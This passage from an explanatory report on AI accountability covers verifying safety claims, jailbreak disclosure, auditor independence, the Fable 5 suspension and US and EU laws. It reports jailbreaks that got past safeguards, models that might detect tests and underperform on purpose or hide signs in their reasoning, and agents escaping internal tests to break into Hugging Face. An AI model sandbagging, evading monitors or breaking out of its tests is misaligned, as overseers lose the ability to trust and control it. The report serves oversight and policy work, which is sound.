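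Cryptography can give stronger evidence, starting with a fingerprint of the model file. A program called a hash function turns the file into a short string of characters, which serves as the fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. But a fingerprint only identifies a file, so the company could publish the fingerprint of the safe model and run a different model.

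Attestation deals with this by having a chip report what it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. A sealed area of a processor starts up. Even the owner of the machine can't read or change what happens inside it.
2. The chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract. The company and the auditor both check the record.
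3. The company sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material.
4. The test runs inside the sealed area. The score goes into a public log, with fingerprints of the model and the test and the chip's signature.
5. When a customer later uses the model in another sealed area, the software there checks the fingerprint first. The customer gets signed evidence that the answer came from the audited model.

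The researchers tested this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary AI chip, and was about 110 times slower. Most of the extra cost came from running the sealed area on general-purpose processors. The researchers expect that AI chips with the same protection could reduce the cost to about five times the normal level. When they wrote, however, such a system couldn't spread one model over several chips, as the largest models require.

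A similar system was tested with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using protected Nvidia chips. By January 2026 it had run only on small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Attestation can prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but it can't show that the test was any good. For the biological claim, the fingerprint would also have to cover the classifiers and how readily they block requests, because a company could weaken the protection without changing the model's weights. The protection also depends on employees who review suspicious accounts, and a fingerprint can't cover their work.

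Everyone involved also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break this kind of hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that a cheat would have to break all of them to fake a result that everyone accepts. But this would put the secrets on more chips, and an attacker would need to break only one to steal them.

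### Proof without trusting the chip

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The company publishes a fingerprint of its weights, runs the model on a prompt, and produces a mathematical proof that weights with this fingerprint give this answer to this prompt. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

The disadvantage is that the method is orders of magnitude slower, according to Schnabl and colleagues. If it were a thousand times slower, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours.

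A company could therefore prove only a sample of its answers. Suppose it secretly used a cheaper, less protected model for 1% of them. If auditors picked 300 past answers at random and demanded a proof for each, they would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one answer from that model. The company would have to record every answer before it knew which ones the auditors would pick.

A zero-knowledge proof shows which model gave an answer, but not whether the answer is safe. The proof would be just as valid if the answer explained how to make a weapon. The method could therefore meet the fourth requirement, but it doesn't replace any of the testing.

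### Checks after release

AI companies change their systems so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as who makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated tools would monitor the model's behaviour for changes.

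They also propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and stops being valid when one of them changes. For the biological claim, one condition would be that the company doesn't give the model a new search tool, since a model can use dangerous information it finds even if it never learned it in training. Nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to cancel a certificate. If every small update did, the company would have to be audited constantly, but ignoring all of them would soon make the certificate meaningless.

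#### When an outsider finds a jailbreak

After release, people outside the company will find weaknesses that the testers missed, and they need somewhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a universal jailbreak produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he got only an automated reply.

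OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons, but researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a secrecy agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need its consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether researchers may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Both companies grade the reports themselves, using criteria researchers can't see.

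Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions would help people who want to misuse it. But these agreements also stop outsiders from learning how often the safeguards fail and how quickly the company repairs them. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 shows that a company can operate with less secrecy. The programme doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

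Barton-Cooper and Gleave want secrecy agreements to cover the full prompts and the harmful answers, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed. In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company at once, and publish figures on how long repairs take. Both test models and would benefit from looser rules, but ordinary software has had a similar clearinghouse, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, although it works only if AI companies choose to respond.

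### Protecting secrets without hiding failures

Companies have good reasons to be careful about what auditors see. Auditors with full access could leak the weights, and a report on the biological tests might teach someone how to repeat the successful attacks.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the first risk. Auditors can run their analyses on the company's servers through a connection that doesn't let them copy the weights. They can first develop their tests on a mock model, which the company then replaces with the real one. For the deepest access, they can work in a secure room on the company's premises. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because rival AI companies regularly try to hire them.

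The protection has to cover the testers as well as the company. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that also stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. Otherwise the company could learn the secret questions and prepare its model for the next round.

A report with dangerous findings needs two versions, a full one for the company's board and sometimes a regulator, and a summary for the public. Someone outside the company should check what the summary leaves out. Khan notes that under OpenAI's June proposal, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it, and decide what to withhold as a trade secret or security risk. Auditors would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the withheld passages had to be secret.

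### The finished claim

With all six requirements included, the company's announcement might look like this:

| Requirement | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Precise claim | Fewer than one in 20 people with a biology degree, an ordinary account, $10,000 and 100 hours could get five of ten secret weapons questions answered in the stated detail. |
| Outside evidence | An auditor we did not choose hired the experts, commissioned the questions and keeps the records. |
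| Adaptive testing | 59 experts each spent 100 hours attacking the final version, and none succeeded. |
| Same model | The auditor regularly compares our public service with the tested version. We have published a fingerprint of the weights, classifiers and settings. |
| Continuing checks | This claim lapses after six months, or earlier if we change anything in the fingerprint, add a tool, or receive a report of a working jailbreak in this area. |
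| Secrets | The public sees the methods and totals. The auditor and the government also see the questions and any successful attacks. |

The announcement is much longer than the original sentence and commits the company to much less, but outsiders can check it. The fourth row is the weakest because a dishonest company might cheat on the comparison. Attestation would be better once it works for models of this size.

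### Safety cases

The claim covers only one route to harm. To show that the whole system is acceptably safe, a company needs a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release, and presents safety cases as one way to do so.

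A safety case starts with a broad conclusion and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For biological weapons, one claim might be that customers can't get dangerous help, supported by the test with 59 experts. Another would be that nobody can steal the weights, and a third that the company would notice and block a new jailbreak within days. If the evidence on theft is poor, a reviewer can see that the conclusion fails however well the jailbreak tests went. A safety case adds no evidence of its own, and a reviewer may overlook a risk that its authors never thought of.

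On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make models harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

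The guidelines include tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and a monitor that can pause a training run automatically. These would have been useful in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models. They therefore wouldn't help anyone check the biological claim. A safety case also needs an outside reader, and Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor verify most or all of it in a second-level audit.

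### Who chooses and pays the checkers?

The finished claim depends on an auditor the company didn't choose, but companies normally choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Other industries often doubt an auditor's independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor might struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers. With five equal clients and no other work, it would get 20% of its fees from each.

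Qualified people are also scarce, and many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that test models, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but this proposal would restrict their own field. Khan suggests the government could do the assessments itself, because the United States has only about five frontier developers. That would remove the commercial pressure, though the government would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

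Another option is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a long period and can watch decisions as staff make them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for such evaluators, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk have publicly supported the idea. But in late September there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). An evaluator can confirm only what the company lets them see. After a year in the same office, they may also find it hard to write a report that damages the people they work with.

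### Models that recognise a test

Even an independent auditor with full access has to assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. If the model detected that the experts' sessions were a test, it might deliberately give poor answers. All 59 would then fail, and the claim could still be false for real customers. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't help, because the tested model would be the same one customers use.

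Testers can use ordinary accounts, with the company's permission but without telling the staff who run the model which ones, so that their sessions are harder to recognise. They can also look inside the model for signs that it is holding back, as Brundage and colleagues recommend from the second level upwards. Both methods require the company's cooperation, and neither is certain to work.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise a test and setting a level at which work has to stop. Some evidence of this recognition comes from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI advises developers to hide this reasoning from the automated graders that score a model during training, because the model might otherwise learn to omit signs that it has recognised a test. The company has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable,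 so test results could become less reliable as outsiders need them more.

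## What changes when a government can enforce the promise?

A government can take a model away from every customer within a day, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Governments can also fine companies that break their own safety policies or hide serious incidents, and by January 2027 the European Union and several American states will have laws that allow this. But these laws mostly require companies to describe and report what they do, and they set no minimum for how hard a model must be to break.

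### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That day it also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times without hearing an objection.

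On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* says it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

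Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1pm the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the cutoff with a script that sent the model a greeting every minute and received the last reply just before 10pm.

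On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had been unavailable for 19 days, came back the next day.

Anthropic maintains that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese developer, found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

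The government's side is known mainly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat because they fell below the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. The source believed the government would never have stepped in if Anthropic had fixed the bypass or paused access instead of dismissing it as an isolated case.

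The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic measured what the bypass had already unlocked, while the government seems to have worried about what else someone might unlock in such a capable model. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the first point, although the company ran the comparison itself. The second is much harder to settle quickly. Anthropic says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later examined both the old safeguards, which the government had treated as inadequate, and the new ones, and found both extraordinarily strong.

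To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the classifier inconveniences programmers in order to block something a weaker model would do for anyone.

### Technology, restraint and state power in the Fable 5 case

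The engineers closed a known gap in less than three weeks, but the 99% figure applies to a single technique and doesn't show how well the model would resist the next one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A government that suspended models whenever someone reported a bypass would therefore have to suspend all of them.

In April Anthropic voluntarily withheld Mythos Preview, yet in June it wouldn't withdraw Fable 5 when the government asked. It may well have been right both times. But a company restrains itself only when it agrees there is a danger, so self-regulation offers little protection when the company is mistaken about the danger.

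The government had the power to act, but export controls were poorly suited to the job because they sort people by nationality, which has little to do with whether they are criminals. On paper, a Canadian nurse working in Boston lost the right to use Fable 5, while an American fraudster kept it. In practice, the fraudster lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones.

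One person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic has since promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside its testers, and warn it promptly about significant jailbreaks. The company had other reasons to cooperate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might hesitate if the government could switch off its products at will. Anthropic also asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer.

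### Review before release

When the government suspended Fable 5, it was already working on a more orderly procedure. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 launched. According to Mondaq (2026), the order lets developers of "covered frontier models" give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier plan. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Several agencies had 60 days to create classified tests of models' cyberattack capabilities, so the tests weren't due until August, too late for Fable 5.

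The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, the government shut down a model by other means, so developers now know that the same could happen to them if they decline a review. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later went through a two-week restricted release to approved organisations. De Mooy (2026) suspects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them.

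With a month of early access, government testers could attack the safeguards as well as measure the model's abilities, and the company could repair any weaknesses before customers used the model. However, the classified tests cover cyber capabilities, so it is unclear whether a model dangerous only in biology would qualify for review.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, takes a different approach by building on the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing. Suppose a company's framework says that two senior employees must approve any copying of its model weights. Before SB 53, the company could ignore the rule and risk only embarrassment. Now it must follow the framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

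But the company still writes the framework, so it can promise less. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The table draws on National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

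| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | Same |
| Developers with the most duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Same |
| What they show the public | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same; the framework must cover the security of weights |
| What they show the state | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, and they must register |
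| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Smaller developers that train a model above the threshold must also publish a basic report on it and report critical incidents. California protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks and lets them sue if their employer retaliates.

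New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. She can't yet penalise anyone under the act because its duties don't begin until January.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but from 2028 it also requires annual independent audits of whether companies followed their frameworks. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, had included third-party audits, but the later SB 53 left them out. In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which set standards for independent AI audits and create a public register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent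 audits, assessments*).

The definitions in these laws leave large gaps. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical incident if it results in death or injury, but nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls also counts, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack for that reason, though its lawyers could have argued otherwise. According to Just Security, California sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, far above the harm from a prompt injection that empties one pensioner's bank account.

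Neither California's law nor New York's lets the state stop a release, and President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" that the federal government was refusing to act while telling the states not to act either (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

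### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act is broader and carries much larger fines. It covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Its security duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models whose failures could cause very large-scale harm. The usual threshold is 10²⁵ calculations in training, a tenth of the American figure.

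Developers of these models must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties and adds that publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt the developer.

The Act doesn't specify how far a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. A code of practice from July 2025, drafted by independent experts, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. One of its three chapters covers safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Just Security criticises both the Act and the code for setting no substantive standard and leaving each company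 to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The duties began in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, order independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, and that refusing to answer its questions is itself an offence.

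### Are the penalties large enough?

The formula from the discussion of self-regulation, C < p × (F + R), gives a rough answer. The same imaginary company would spend $100 million to keep the promise (C) and lose $300 million in business from a scandal (R). The table assumes that the company sells $20 billion worth of AI services a year, commits a single violation and receives the highest possible fine (F).

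| Law | Highest fine | Chance of being caught above which keeping the promise is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 33.3% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 33.2% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 33.0% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 11.1% |

The American fines make almost no difference to a company of this size unless the state can prove many violations. The state laws are more likely to work by raising the chance of getting caught, since they require incident reports and protect employees who speak up. The European fine makes a considerable difference, but the company would still save money by breaking its promise if the chance of getting caught were only one in ten.

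None of these figures includes sales lost in a forced shutdown. Anthropic lost all sales of Fable 5 for 19 days, and a company that fears a similar shutdown may put more work into its safeguards than any of these fines would justify.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office began cautiously. According to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both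 companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing their replies.

Such a case may depend on whether the Act applied at all. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not tests under real conditions. The break-ins, the most serious security failures of 2026, happened during internal tests, so many lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market.

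California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. He called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a case based on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. These are old, general rules that don't depend on whether an incident fits a new definition. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", and says it has strengthened its controls on agents and isolated its tests better.

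Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would resemble the pause companies once promised to impose on themselves.

The Federal Trade Commission also relies on general consumer law. Its investigation became public on 30 September, a day after six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands of more than 50 pages each, as reported in The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency wants records of safety incidents and safeguards, and marketing material it can compare with them. The inquiry is an early test of the Cato Institute's argument that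 existing law can make voluntary promises enforceable.

### Do governments know enough?

Many opponents of regulation doubt that officials understand the technology, and some supporters share this doubt. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the American government as short of both technical expertise and the capacity to regulate AI. The Fable 5 case fits this description. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and the government imposed its controls within a day of hearing about it.

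Governments can hire or borrow experts. The EU's AI Office was adding 38 people in the summer of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and it can call on a panel of 60 scientists. New York has opened a research centre, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test AI systems and help officials review companies' frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which shows that a public body can do this work well. But the EU is adding only about one person for each of the more than 30 companies, so its office will depend heavily on outside evaluators.

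### Regulating companies instead of models

A second objection is that laws lock in bad measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the American threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations as their example. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below this threshold but beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. It did so partly by taking more time to compute each answer, and the threshold covers only the computing done in training.

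Even the computing done in training is hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway. It may also use a large model to design a smaller one. Lawmakers would have to decide which of these calculations count, and each state might decide differently. The RAISE Act settles part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. De Mooy defends such thresholds as only a screen that shows regulators where to look more closely.

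Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover whole companies instead. It would apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount, whatever models it built. This would include perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. The rules could then deal with problems that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

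The events of 2026 strengthen their case. Unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and lawyers are now arguing about whether a law that regulates models on the market covers unreleased ones. A law that regulated companies would avoid that argument. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already partly do this, because they take a developer's revenue into account and cover risks from internal use. But revenue is an odd test for a young industry. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, whereas a test based on spending would catch it.

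A weakness of this approach is that, as costs fall, a small firm may one day produce something dangerous on a modest budget. This is one reason to keep some rules for models too, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose abolishing them.

Lawmakers also have to choose between rules that go out of date and rules that require very little. The EU's duty to reduce risk won't go out of date, but only because it doesn't specify how large the reduction must be. A law could instead require every developer to state which attackers its safeguards can resist and to have outsiders test that claim, with a regulator updating the tests each year.

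### When secrecy hides mistakes

Governments have the same good reason as auditors to keep their test questions secret. But under Executive Order 14409, the criteria for choosing models are also classified, so a developer can't predict whether the government will want to review its model. Outsiders also can't judge whether a decision such as the Fable 5 suspension was prudent, because even the letter to Anthropic contained no specifics. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told its own testing body to stop publishing assessments of models.

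De Mooy accepts that a review before release is reasonable but objects to how the government runs it. She points out that export rules have long stated which encryption key lengths and processor speeds bring a product under control, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The same approach could work for AI. She also wants the government to give written reasons and allow appeals. If a review ran past its deadline, she would let the developer release the model unless officials named a law that allowed them to stop it. Officials might object that a list of worrying abilities would help hostile states choose which models to steal, but that wouldn't justify concealing how long reviews take or how many models fail.

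### Competitors abroad

Laws can also reach foreign companies, which weakens the last objection, that strict rules hold back careful companies while foreign rivals carry on. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells there, and Chinese firms were among those it questioned in August. New York's law covers models that operate in the state, wherever their developers are based. Foreign governments may resist, though. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could lead to a trade dispute.

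Open-weight models are harder to regulate. A regulator can fine the developer but can't recall the copies, and criminals will use a model even if no company is allowed to sell it. Just Security therefore suggests intervening earlier, by controlling the specialised chips that frontier models need. Only a handful of companies make these chips or the machines that produce them, so governments could require a licence for the largest training runs. This would only help for a while, because the technology eventually spreads, and a developer abroad that already had enough chips wouldn't need a licence.
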